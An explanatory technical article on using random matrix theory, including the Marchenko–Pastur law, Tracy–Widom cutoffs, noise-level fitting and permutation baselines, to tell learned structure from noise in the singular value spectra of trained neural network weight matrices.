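# Random matrix baselines for separating learned structure from noise in neural network weights

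## What a random baseline for trained weights is

Random matrix theory is the branch of mathematics that describes the properties large tables of random numbers share. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used it to study the weights of neural networks, the numbers that training adjusts. Weights start out random, and the theory predicts in some detail what they would look like if training had not changed them. A departure from that prediction may therefore reflect something the network learned.

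The comparison takes little compute because it needs only the weights, not training data or runs of the network. Its results are easy to over-interpret, though. Weights that look random may still carry information, and much of the difficulty in the subject comes from assuming that they don't.

### Weight matrices and their singular values

A neural network passes a vector (a list of numbers) through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W, and most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to the result. Before training, software fills W with random numbers. Glorot initialization, a common method, draws every entry independently from the same distribution, with mean zero and a variance that depends on the layer's size. Training then changes the entries in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on a batch of examples.

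We learn little from the individual entries of W, so the usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes W as a product U S Vᵀ. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the columns of U, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. S is diagonal and holds the nonnegative singular values ν. W maps each right singular vector to the corresponding left singular vector, multiplied by its singular value ν.

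Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends the input (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is √45 ≈ 6.71 times as long as the input. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is √5 ≈ 2.24 times as long. The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, so these are the singular directions, and 6.71 and 2.24 are the singular values. The decomposition also splits the matrix into a sum of two simpler ones:

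- from ν ≈ 6.71, the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5)
- from ν ≈ 2.24, the matrix with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

Setting the smaller singular value to zero deletes the second piece and leaves the first intact. Researchers can delete a piece of a real network in the same way, which is called ablation, and measure how much worse the network performs.

W has n rows and m columns, with n at least m, so it has m singular values. A layer's matrix with more columns than rows can be transposed to fit this convention, which leaves the singular values unchanged and swaps the left and right singular vectors. The aspect ratio is q = m/n, and σ is the standard deviation of the entries in the random part of W. Instead of the singular values ν, many authors use the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are ν², sometimes divided by n.

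### The matrices inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers, stacks of blocks with the same internal layout. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole stack. Each block reads from this stream and adds the result of its computation back in.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) uses the common names for the weight matrices. A block begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices each turn a token's vector into a new one, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much the first token draws on the second. The value matrix produces the information that the first token receives from the second. The attention-output matrix maps the combined result back into the residual stream. A feedforward part then processes each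 token separately. Its up-projection matrix sends the vector into a wider space, and its down-projection matrix brings it back. Some models add a gate-projection matrix, whose output multiplies the up-projected vector entry by entry.

These matrices are large. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models that Staats and colleagues examined, the query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, with nearly 17 million entries and 4,096 singular values. Theorems about very large matrices are good approximations at this size.

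### What noise looks like, and noise with a signal in it

The Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law describes the singular values of random matrices whose entries are independent, with mean zero and equal variance σ². As such a matrix grows, its singular values settle into a continuous band, called the bulk, with two definite ends, called the edges. The position and shape of the bulk depend on σ and the dimensions of the matrix, and hardly at all on whether the entries came from a normal distribution, a uniform distribution or another distribution with finite variance. For a square matrix, the histogram of singular values is a quarter circle.

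The spectrum of a freshly initialized layer can be predicted without measuring it. After training, some singular values may lie above or below the predicted band. These are called outliers, or spikes.

The simplest account of where they come from is the spiked model, W = signal + noise. The noise is a random matrix of the kind just described. The signal has low rank, meaning that it is a sum of a few pieces like the two in the example above, each with its own strength θ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2012) showed in *The Singular Values and Vectors of Low Rank Perturbations* that a piece of signal pushes a singular value out of the bulk only if θ exceeds a critical threshold, the BBP transition. Below this threshold, the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk even though the matrix contains signal.

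The model roughly suits neural networks because training starts from noise and adds a learned part to it. However, the theorems assume that the signal's directions are independent of the noise, while training computes every update using the current weights, which include the initial noise. The rank of the learned part also depends on the task, so one has to check how low it is.

### Where the reasoning came from

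Physicists used random matrices this way long before there were trained networks. A heavy nucleus has many energy levels, which are in principle the eigenvalues of a matrix, the Hamiltonian, that encodes the forces inside the nucleus. In the 1950s nobody knew that matrix. As Forrester recounts in *Spacing distributions in random matrix ensembles*, Eugene Wigner replaced it with a large random symmetric matrix and asked whether the eigenvalues had the same statistics as the energy levels.

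Wigner presented his guess about the gaps between neighbouring energy levels at a conference in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in November 1956. According to *From Quantum Systems to L-Functions* (2015), experimenters had by then clearly resolved at most 20 levels in any one nucleus, too few for a real test. Two years later, groups at Brookhaven and Oak Ridge pooled the world's data and found the marked shortage of very closely spaced levels that Wigner had predicted.

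Weidenmüller and Mitchell (2008), in *Random Matrices and Chaos in Nuclear Physics*, call a system "generic" if its fluctuations match the random matrix prediction. The spectrum of such a system allows no conclusion beyond the average spacing of its levels. If the fluctuations do not match, the spectrum may hold further information about the system, as with an oscillator whose levels are exactly evenly spaced. The nucleus is not random, since it has one definite Hamiltonian. Its match with random matrices meant only that this Hamiltonian could not be determined from the fluctuations.

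Finance brought the method closer to its present form, because a table of stock returns is rectangular, like a weight matrix, and the MP law applies. In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues studied 406 stocks from the S&P 500 over 1,309 trading days between 1991 and 1996. They compared the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix with those expected under the null hypothesis that the stocks were unrelated. The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times the predicted maximum. Its eigenvector weighted all the stocks roughly equally, so it reflected the movement of the market as a whole. Even this early baseline had an adjustable parameter, the assumed noise variance, and the random prediction accounted for 94% of the eigenvalues only after they lowered it from 1 to 0.74 to get the best fit.

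In *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (2001), Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues found the same pattern, with most eigenvalues inside the random bounds, in three larger collections of US stock data. Bernd Rosenow, a co-author, later helped apply the test to neural networks.

### Trained networks: bulk, spikes and heavy tails

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) established the standard approach for neural networks. Martin and Mahoney modelled a trained matrix as noise plus signal and compared each layer's spectrum with the Marchenko-Pastur (MP) law across many published networks.

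The spectra of small, old networks looked much like the stock market's. In a retrained LeNet5, a digit recognizer from the 1990s, one layer has a 2,450 by 500 matrix. The MP curve fits the bulk of its 500 singular values very well. A little of the spectrum extends past the curve's upper edge, and several clear spikes lie beyond that, the largest at roughly 2.7 times the edge. The plot for this layer shows a size that separates signal from noise.

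In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and in nearly every other large model Martin and Mahoney examined, the spectrum decays gradually into a long tail with no visible edge. They proposed describing such layers with heavy-tailed random matrices, whose entries come from distributions in which very large values are fairly common. Others dispute that the tails follow a power law. Whether or not they do, the lack of an edge is a problem for any method that starts by separating the bulk from the outliers.

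They also showed that size alone does not explain the difference. When they cut the batch size (the number of examples behind each training step) from 500 to 2, the spectrum of one small network changed from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and the network's accuracy on new images rose along the way.

### The zero-information hypothesis

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) treats random matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis", so that deviations from it indicate something specific to the system. As with any null hypothesis, agreement between a trained matrix and the baseline means the test has failed to reject randomness. If the matrix deviates from the baseline, something other than chance has shaped its weights, most likely training.

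Weights can match the random baseline even when they are learned, as an example from Thamm and colleagues shows. A teacher network with fixed random weights labels a set of inputs, and a student network with the same architecture learns to reproduce the labels. A perfect student can end up with the teacher's weights, in which case everything in the student's weights is learned, yet they match the baseline exactly. Thamm and colleagues argue that image classification is different because the learned rule fits in a low-rank matrix on top of the initial noise, but they leave open whether this holds for other problems.

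Disagreement with the baseline doesn't always indicate useful learned structure. The baseline may be the wrong one. Regularization, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, can shift a whole spectrum away from its starting position, so Staats and colleagues set σ from each trained matrix rather than from its initialization. Outliers also need not be useful. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes large outliers, called "Correlation Traps", that accompany overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples at the expense of new ones.

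Current practice is often less cautious than this. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats outliers as task-relevant directions and the bulk as noise-like. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) labels every singular value above the upper edge "signal", but acknowledges that the threshold is approximate because trained weights are not Gaussian noise. These are fine as working labels, but the spectrum alone cannot show whether a network uses a given direction, because that depends on the network's behaviour.

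### Lazy and rich learning

How much we can learn from a spectrum also depends on how far the weights moved during training. In lazy learning, the weights barely move and the network gets its results from many tiny adjustments, while in rich learning they end up far from their initial values. Learning was lazy if replacing the trained network with its linear approximation around the initial weights hardly changes its accuracy.

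Thamm and colleagues trained the same small network in both ways on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They multiplied the network's final outputs by a single parameter α before converting them to probabilities, and rescaled the loss to match. A large α shrinks the updates and makes learning lazy.

| Regime | α | Test accuracy | Singular values of the second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
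| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | more large values than in the typical case |
| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | bulk with some large values above it |
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | almost unchanged from the MP law |

The lazy network reached 50.4% accuracy, where guessing would score 10%, so it learned something, yet the spectrum of this layer shows almost no sign of it. This is partly because the layer did not matter very much. When the researchers restored its initial matrix, accuracy fell to 42.3%. Still, the trained matrix accounted for those eight points even though its spectrum looks almost like that of a random matrix.

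The comparison was also too insensitive to detect the change δW = W − W₀, where W₀ is the initial matrix, because δW was tiny compared with W₀. When Thamm and colleagues subtracted W₀ and examined δW alone, a low-rank part stood out. Subtracting W₀ requires the initial weights, which people who download a finished model usually don't have.

### The order of the analysis

These difficulties suggest an order of work. The first step is to choose the baseline, since every later step measures a departure from it. The baseline gives the edge of the bulk, and the next step is to find the detection limit, which is how strong a learned component must be to produce an outlier. Tests on the singular vectors and on the gaps between singular values can then pick up structure that the histogram misses. Asking what the outliers represent is worthwhile only after these steps. Ablation then tests whether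 the network depends on the parts in question, including the bulk. Denoising, which cuts or shrinks singular values to recover the signal, comes last because it uses the results of all the earlier steps.

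## Finding where the noise bulk ends

The simplest baseline treats the random part of W as independent entries with mean zero and the same variance σ². The procedure starts from a formula for the bulk, and most of the effort goes into estimating σ, the formula's only unknown. Trained matrices sometimes need a more elaborate baseline, but the procedure stays much the same.

### The Marchenko–Pastur density

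For a large n by m matrix of independent entries, the MP law gives the density of the singular values as

P(ν) = √[(ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)] / (π m σ² ν)

for ν between the two edges, and zero elsewhere. The edges are

ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m).

The aspect ratio q fixes the shape of the curve. Changing σ only stretches it or squeezes it.

For a matrix with n = 4,096 rows, m = 1,024 columns and σ = 0.02 (Glorot initialization uses about 0.0198 at this size), the edges lie at 0.02 × (64 − 32) = 0.64 and 0.02 × (64 + 32) = 1.92. If the matrix is pure noise, all 1,024 singular values fall between these edges, apart from small fluctuations. In the middle, at ν = 1.28, the density is about 0.96, so an interval of width 0.01 contains about ten singular values. The last interval of that width below the upper edge contains only about one.

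*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) uses ν²/n instead of ν. On that scale the edges are σ²(1 ± √q)², or 0.0001 and 0.0009 in the example. Multiplying these by n and taking square roots gives 0.64 and 1.92 again.

### Why the spectrum has edges

The spectrum of a random matrix has definite ends, even though the normal distribution its entries come from has none. To see why, we can multiply a fixed input vector of length one by W. Each of the 4,096 output entries is a random number with standard deviation σ, so the length of the output is close to σ√n = 1.28. That length varies by only about 0.014 from one random matrix to the next, because thousands of independent contributions average out.

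The singular vectors, however, depend on W. The top right singular vector is the input direction that W stretches most, and a search through 1,024 dimensions finds directions that W stretches much more than average. The top singular value is the largest value of uᵀWv over all unit output vectors u and unit input vectors v. The best u for a fixed v gives about σ√n, and the best v for a fixed u gives about σ√m. When both are free, the two amounts add in a large matrix, which gives σ(√n + √m). Choosing the input that W stretches least can instead lower the length by about σ√m, which gives the lower edge. A singular value noticeably beyond either edge would require a large share of the entries to line up by chance, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the matrix grows.

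The width of the bulk is therefore 2σ√m, and its centre is σ√n. A tall, narrow matrix has a narrow bulk far from zero. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) shows this with simulated matrices whose smaller dimension stays at 4,000 while the larger one grows from 4,000 to 16,000. The lower edge is zero when the larger dimension is 4,000. When it reaches 16,000, the aspect ratio is the same as in the example, and the upper edge is three times the lower one.

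### The Tracy–Widom correction

The MP edges are limits for infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix the top singular value fluctuates around the upper edge, and a test for outliers has to allow for this. Johnstone (2001), in *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in principal components analysis*, found the law of the fluctuations for normally distributed entries. Take the square of the top singular value, divide it by σ², subtract a centre and divide by a scale, where

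centre = (√(n−1) + √m)²

scale = (√(n−1) + √m) × (1/√(n−1) + 1/√m)^(1/3).

As the matrix grows, the distribution of the result approaches the Tracy–Widom distribution of order 1. This has no elementary formula, but *The Distributions of Random Matrix Theory* expresses it through the solution of a differential equation, and statistical software can compute it. The distribution has a mean of about −1.21 and a standard deviation of about 1.27, and 95% of it lies below 0.98.

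For the example matrix, n is so large that replacing n − 1 with n changes the final cutoff by less than 0.0002. The centre is then 96² = 9,216 and the scale is 34.6. The 95% cutoff is 9,216 + 0.98 × 34.6 ≈ 9,250, whose square root is about 96.18. Multiplying by 0.02 gives a corrected cutoff of about 1.9235, up from 1.920 without the correction.

The correction is small because the density falls to zero like a square root at the edge. The top few singular values therefore already lie within a few hundredths of 1.92, and the top one has a standard deviation of only about 0.005. Relative to the edge, the fluctuations shrink in proportion to m^(−2/3), the rate given in *SETOL* (2025), a theory of how layer spectra relate to network quality. Even so, about 17% of pure-noise matrices have a top singular value above the uncorrected edge, so a known false-alarm rate requires the correction.

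It matters more for small matrices. Transformers divide attention into parallel heads, each with its own narrow query and key matrices. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, one head's query matrix is 768 by 64. With σ = 0.02 throughout, the cutoffs are as follows.

| Matrix | Upper edge | 95% cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 by 1,024 | 1.920 | 1.924 | 0.2% |
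| 768 by 64 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.7% |
| 64 by 64 | 0.320 | 0.326 | 1.9% |

The cutoff also needs to be higher when many matrices are tested at once. A large language model has hundreds of weight matrices, or thousands if attention heads are counted separately. At the 95% cutoff, 1,000 matrices of pure noise would yield about 50 false outliers. To keep the chance of even one false outlier at 5%, the cutoff for each matrix has to use a Tracy–Widom value of about 4.7 instead of 0.98. This puts the cutoff at 1.937 for the 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, still within 1% of the edge, and at roughly 0.35 for a 64 by 64 matrix, 9% above the edge.

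The theorem describes the limit as matrices grow, and its accuracy at finite sizes depends on the choice of centre and scale. *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues* (Ma, 2012) shows that a careful choice makes the error shrink like m^(−2/3). In the paper's numerical tests, this choice cut the relative error at the usual significance levels by more than half for rectangular matrices, even when the smaller dimension was 2. These results, like Johnstone's, are for normally distributed entries.

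### How an error in σ moves the edge

Both edges are proportional to σ, so a 1% error in σ moves the upper edge of the example matrix by 0.019, more than five times the Tracy–Widom correction. If the estimate is 1% too low, two or three noise singular values end up above the predicted edge. If it is 5% too low, the predicted edge drops to 1.824 and about 29 noise singular values look like learned structure. If the estimate is too high, real outliers can fall below the predicted edge and be missed.

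The standard deviation of all the entries in W is a good estimate of σ for an untrained matrix, but in a trained one it counts the learned part as noise. The squared singular values of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. For the noise in the example, that sum is about 4,194,304 × 0.0004 ≈ 1,678. If training adds 20 components of strength θ = 5, unrelated to the noise, they contribute another 20 × 25 = 500, and the variance of the entries rises from 0.00040 to 0.00052. The estimate of σ becomes 0.0228, which is 14% too high, and the predicted upper edge moves from 1.92 to 2.19. A singular value of 2.1, which is well outside the true bulk, would then be classified as noise.

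Randomly shuffling the entries of W and measuring the edge of the shuffled matrix also overestimates the noise edge, because shuffling keeps every entry and therefore the inflated variance.

The mistake is visible at the lower end of the spectrum. With σ = 0.0228, the predicted lower edge is 0.73, but the smallest singular values of the matrix are near 0.64.

### Matching the middle of the spectrum

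A better estimate of σ uses the part of the spectrum that outliers barely affect. The simplest version, from Gavish and Donoho, needs only the median singular value. For a 4:1 matrix of the example's size, the MP law puts the median at 61.25σ, so dividing the observed median by 61.25 gives an estimate of σ. The 20 learned components occupy the top 20 ranks, which pushes the median up slightly. The resulting upper edge is about 1.93 instead of 2.19.

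Ke, Ma and Lin (2020), in *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*, extended this to a whole range of singular values. They call the method bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA). They designed it for tables of data, with observations as rows and variables as columns, but it carries over directly to a weight matrix:

1. Square the singular values, divide them by n and sort them. Discard the largest 20% and the smallest 20%, which leaves 615 of the 1,024 in the example.
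2. For each value that remains, compute what the MP law with σ = 1 predicts at the same rank.
3. Plot the observed values against the predicted ones and fit a straight line through the origin by least squares. The slope is the estimate of σ², since a change in σ² multiplies every predicted value by the same factor.
4. Put the estimate into the Tracy–Widom cutoff and count the singular values above it. The user chooses the false-alarm rate, and Ke and colleagues recommend 10%.

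The median method is the special case in which a single point fixes the line. Using hundreds of points makes the slope less sensitive to chance. In one simulation, Ke and colleagues hid 10 components in a 1,000 by 500 table with a noise variance of 2. The middle 300 eigenvalues gave an estimate of 2.04, and the resulting cutoff gave exactly 10 components. A common alternative is to look for a bend in the plot of sorted eigenvalues, but this plot had bends at 6, 7, 10 and 11. Ke and colleagues also proved that the error in σ² shrinks about as fast as 1/n. This result doesn't require normally distributed entries, but it does require the number of learned components to stay fixed as the matrix grows.

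That last condition is the doubtful one for neural networks. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) applied a variant of BEMA that fits the line to the singular values themselves to small image classifiers. In the first layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, they counted 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values. The 20% trim removes only the top 204, so about 20 of those outliers had been used to set the noise level. Trimming more from the top and repeating the fit until the discarded part covers all the outliers would fix this, but would leave fewer points to fit.

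### Fitting a smoothed density

Another approach fits the MP curve to the shape of the histogram. A histogram depends on where its bins fall, so the first step is to smooth the spectrum by Gaussian broadening. Each singular value νₖ becomes a narrow bell curve centred on νₖ, and the average of all m bell curves is the smoothed density. The width of each curve adapts to the local spacing:

widthₖ = (νₖ₊ₐ − νₖ₋ₐ)/2,

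where a is a window size, usually 15. In the middle of the example's spectrum, where singular values are about 0.001 apart, the width is about 0.015. Near the ends it grows, which blurs the very edges one wants to find, and the outermost 15 singular values on each side lack a full set of neighbours. The second step, in the version that Nishikawa and colleagues use, is to adjust σ until the squared differences between the smoothed density and the MP density, summed over all the singular values, are as small as possible.

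This fit assumes that almost the whole spectrum is bulk. The smoothed density and the MP curve each have a total area of one. If a fifth of the singular values lie outside the bulk, the area under the smoothed density within the bulk is only four-fifths, so no choice of σ makes the two curves agree there.

Thamm and colleagues avoid the problem with a modified MP curve. They set the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value, then fit the upper edge and σ separately, although in the strict law σ determines both edges. Fitting them separately allows the area under the curve to fall below one. The MP formula gives this area as (ν₊ − ν₋)²/(4mσ²), which they use to estimate the share of singular values that still follow the law. If the fitted edges in the example stay at 0.64 and 1.92 but only 90% of the singular values remain between them, the fitted σ is 0.0211, even though the noise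 has a standard deviation of 0.02. Because σ sets the height of the curve in this method, the fitted upper edge should be used directly rather than recomputed from σ.

The modified fit is weakest at its lower edge, which depends on one observed value. If training produces a single unusually small singular value, the whole curve starts too low. The free upper edge also makes a close fit easier to obtain, so a close fit is weaker evidence for the MP law than it would be with only one parameter.

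The choice of method matters more for some layers than for others. Nishikawa and colleagues counted outliers with both BEMA and the one-parameter fit to the smoothed density, in networks trained on either MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or the harder CIFAR-10. Their LeNet is an enlarged version of the original digit recognizer.

| Layer | Singular values | MNIST: BEMA / broadening | CIFAR-10: BEMA / broadening |
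|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, first layer | 1,024 | 51 / 47 | 226 / 260 |
| Fully connected network, second layer | 512 | 20 / 17 | 95 / 112 |
| LeNet, fully connected layer | 500 | 53 / 53 | 138 / 117 |

The two methods give nearly the same outlier counts on MNIST, but their counts differ by 15 to 18% on CIFAR-10, where the spectra fit the MP law less well. Neither method is consistently stricter, so anyone reporting an outlier count from such a layer should name the method used.

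### Recognizing a bad fit

All of these procedures return a value for σ, even when the bulk does not follow the MP law. The most useful check is the plot from step 3 of BEMA. If the baseline is right, the points in the middle lie on a straight line through the origin, and only the outliers depart from it. Ke and colleagues simulated a 1,000 by 200 table in which the noise variance differs from column to column, and the points did not follow such a line. A version of BEMA with a second parameter for the spread of the variances restored the line and found the correct number of components, five.

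Varying the trim provides another check. Ke and colleagues report that the result hardly depends on how much is discarded, as long as it is not too little. If σ changes noticeably when the trim goes from 20% to 30%, the middle of the spectrum probably does not have the MP shape, or learned components have reached into it. If the upper and lower ends of the bulk require different values of σ, the entries are not all independent with equal variance.

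The fit to the MP law has to be checked separately for each matrix. Berlyand and colleagues fitted the law to the layers of ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. For one projection matrix, the fit error was 0.01 and 99.73% of the spectrum lay in the bulk. For another matrix in the same trained network, the error was 0.74 and 73% of the spectrum lay in the bulk. The edge computed for the first matrix has roughly its theoretical meaning, but for the second it is little more than a convention, so their method for removing weights protects layers with poor fits. They don't claim that every direction below the edge is noise, even where the fit is good.

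### Square matrices and the lower edge

In a square matrix, √n − √m is zero, so the bulk extends down to zero. Many transformer weight matrices are square, including the 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix of Llama-3.1-8B. For a random matrix of that size with σ = 0.02, the upper edge of the bulk is at 2.56. Singular values near zero are about 0.0005 apart, and the smallest is typically around 0.0002.

A square matrix therefore cannot have lower outliers. In the 4,096 by 1,024 example, a singular value of 0.3 would stand out clearly because it is less than half the lower edge. In a square matrix, the same value would sit inside the bulk with hundreds of others below it. The smallest eigenvalue also fluctuates differently in the two cases. For rectangular matrices, Ma showed that its logarithm, suitably centred and scaled, follows a mirror image of the Tracy–Widom distribution, which gives a cutoff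 for lower outliers. That result does not cover square matrices.

We also can't estimate σ from a lower edge at zero, because the edge stays there whatever σ is. We can no longer compare the two edges, and have only the shape of the bulk and its upper end. This is harmless for the modified fit. Thamm and colleagues' main example is a 512 by 512 layer, where the smallest singular value is close to zero before and after training.

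The histogram of ν² for a square matrix has a tall peak at zero even before training, so the peak alone does not show that training has switched off a large group of directions. It appears because the quarter circle that describes the singular values is flat near zero, and squaring crowds the small values together. In a rectangular matrix, a peak at zero would be a real departure from the baseline, because the MP law leaves a gap above zero. According to *SETOL*, well-trained rectangular layers generally have no zero singular values, as the law predicts.

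## Choosing the random baseline for a real trained matrix

A matrix of independent entries with equal variance is a good model of a weight matrix before training, but often a poor one afterwards. Training changes the overall size of the entries, gives some rows larger norms than others and can leave a few entries far larger than the rest. Researchers therefore use several baselines, each of which keeps some properties of the real matrix and randomizes the others. If a change made by training also appears in the baseline, the comparison will not show it as learned structure.

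There are six main candidates:

- A fresh draw from the initialization keeps the matrix's dimensions and the recipe for its entries.
- The step-0 checkpoint is the actual matrix from which training started.
- An MP law with a fitted σ keeps the dimensions and the noise level of the trained matrix.
- A permuted matrix keeps every trained entry but moves it to a random position.
- A norm-matched random matrix keeps the lengths of the rows and columns.
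- A simulated product multiplies random matrices in the same way as the network combines its trained ones.

### Baselines built from the initial weights

A fresh draw from the initialization distribution reflects nothing that happened in training, so even a uniform change of scale counts as a departure from it. This baseline also requires knowing exactly how the matrix was initialized. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Hari Prakash and Charles Martin trained a digit classifier whose first layer is a 784 by 200 matrix. They used PyTorch's default initialization but multiplied every parameter by 8. Under the default, the entries have a standard deviation σ of about 0.0206, and the bulk of the singular values ends at 0.87. Multiplying by 8 gives a bulk that runs from 2.29 to 6.95. Anyone who assumed the default would therefore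 find all 200 singular values of the untrained matrix above the edge.

The step-0 checkpoint removes this uncertainty. It also makes it possible to study the change in the weights directly, as Thamm and colleagues did when they subtracted the initial matrix. Both baselines run into trouble with weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In AdamW, a common training algorithm, each step multiplies W by 1 − ηγ, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and γ is the strength of the decay, and then adds an update. The final matrix is therefore

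W = cW₀ + U,

where W₀ is the initial matrix, U is the sum of the updates (each reduced by later decay), and c is close to exp(−γ × the sum of all learning rates).

The shrinkage can be severe. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a billion parameters on 20 billion to 400 billion tokens, using about 2.1 million tokens per step. They set γ to 0.1 and lowered the learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.00004 along a cosine curve. These settings determine c. The last column applies c to the 4,096 by 1,024 example with σ = 0.02, whose bulk initially ends at 1.92.

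| Training tokens | Steps | c | Upper edge of the initial bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 9,500 | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 100 billion | 47,700 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 400 billion | 190,700 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

The trained matrices did not shrink at this rate. Borodin and colleagues report that the norms of their weight matrices peaked at around 100 billion tokens, by which point W₀ had lost about 65% of its size, so the updates must have made up the difference. After a long run with weight decay, very little of the bulk can be left over from the initialization. The bulk may still look random, since every update depends on a random batch of examples, but we can no longer argue that it contains no learned structure on the grounds that training left it unchanged.

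Subtracting W₀ is also misleading here. If c is 0.35, the difference W − W₀ contains −0.65W₀, a random matrix whose bulk ends at 1.25 in the example, so part of what looks like noise added by training is the initial matrix with its sign flipped. Subtracting cW₀ avoids this. One can compute c from the training schedule or, if the updates are nearly unrelated to W₀, estimate it by regressing the entries of W on those of W₀.

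### An MP law with a fitted noise level

Fitting σ to the trained matrix accounts for any uniform change of scale. It also accounts for noise that the updates added, if that noise has independent entries of equal variance. Only the shape of the spectrum, including any outliers, then remains as evidence of learning. This makes the fitted Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law the usual choice for a model downloaded without its initial weights.

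The fit can fail completely. In AlexNet's 4,096 by 4,096 layer, Martin and Mahoney found no good match even when they adjusted both σ and q, although the matrix's dimensions determine q. In the 9,216 by 4,096 layer, they could match much of the bulk, but their choice of σ determined where its edge fell, so the number of outliers above the edge depends on that choice as well as on the network.

*Decoding Transformers Spectra*, a preprint on transformer weights, adds bootstrap calibration, which uses resampling to estimate how much a statistic varies by chance. It reports that feedforward layers follow the MP law more closely than attention and embedding layers, whose deviations at the edge are "consistent with Tracy–Widom statistics". But noise alone produces such deviations, so they are not evidence of learning by themselves.

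### Permuting the trained entries

The permuted baseline is made by randomly shuffling the entries of W across the whole matrix. This keeps the distribution of the entries exactly but destroys their arrangement. A low-rank component depends on the arrangement, so it stands out against the permuted matrix. If training only made the distribution of the entries less Gaussian, without arranging them, the comparison shows no difference.

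To get a cutoff without the Tracy–Widom formula, one can repeat the shuffle a few hundred times, record the largest singular value each time, and take the 95th percentile. This cutoff accounts for the matrix's finite size and for entries that are not normally distributed. However, learned structure still inflates the variance and raises the cutoff, as with the 20 components of strength 5 in the earlier example.

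Borodin and colleagues correct for this in four steps:

1. Permute the entries of W.
2. Measure the scale of the entries in the permuted matrix.
3. Compute the MP edge from that scale.
4. Subtract the share of the variance that belongs to singular values above this edge, and compute the edge again.

In the example, each of the 20 components produces a singular value near 5.20, and together they account for about 541 of the total squared size of 2,178. Removing them lowers the estimate of σ from 0.0228 to 0.01975 and the edge from 2.19 to about 1.90. The new edge is about 1% too low because each outlier also contains a little noise, which the correction removes along with the signal, but it is still far more accurate than the uncorrected edge. The subtraction would miss a learned singular value of 2.1, which is below the first edge, so the last step is worth repeating until the edge stops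 changing.

### Correlation traps

Shuffling a matrix moves a very large entry but doesn't change its value. Suppose that one entry of the example matrix equals 3, or 150 times σ. Whatever its position, its column has a length of at least 3, so the matrix stretches some input by at least that factor. The top singular value is about 3.34, well above the bulk, both before and after the shuffle. Comparing W with its permuted version therefore doesn't reveal this outlier, but comparing the permuted matrix with an MP law can.

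This second comparison tests for correlation traps, which are outliers in the permuted matrix. The term dates back at least to Martin's *How to Determine if Your Machine Learning Model is Overtrained* (2021), though Prakash and Martin credit it to *SETOL*, which appeared four years later. In the 2021 article, Martin argued that an overtrained layer may have some unusually large entries in which correlations become "trapped". A well-trained layer, by contrast, should look like an ordinary random matrix after permutation, even if its original spectrum has a long tail. *Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a set of slides from Martin's firm, Calculation Consulting, attributes traps to learning rates that are too large.

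Permutation also preserves the mean of the entries. If every entry of the example matrix is too high by 0.001, a twentieth of σ, the shift adds a rank-one component of strength 0.001 × √(4,096 × 1,024) ≈ 2.05. This produces a singular value of about 2.53, which permutation does not remove. Apart from chance, a permuted matrix can have outliers only because of large entries or a nonzero mean. Subtracting the mean before the test distinguishes these two causes.

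Prakash and Martin make a related distinction between traps whose singular vectors are concentrated on a few coordinates, as happens with a large entry, and traps whose singular vectors are spread across many, as happens with a shifted mean. In their experiments, how concentrated a trap was gave only limited information about whether it affected the network's accuracy.

Traps appeared late in grokking experiments, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly long before its accuracy on new examples rises. When training continued far beyond that rise, accuracy on new examples fell again. In the digit classifier, the permuted layers had no traps before the fall. At the end of training, after ten million steps, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average and the second had one. With a small weight decay, the first layer had 2 and accuracy fell less. Shrinking all the weights uniformly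 would not have lowered the count, because the fitted MP edge shrinks with them. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition showed the same pattern. Its mean test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, and each of its eight weight matrices went from no traps to between 3 and 7.

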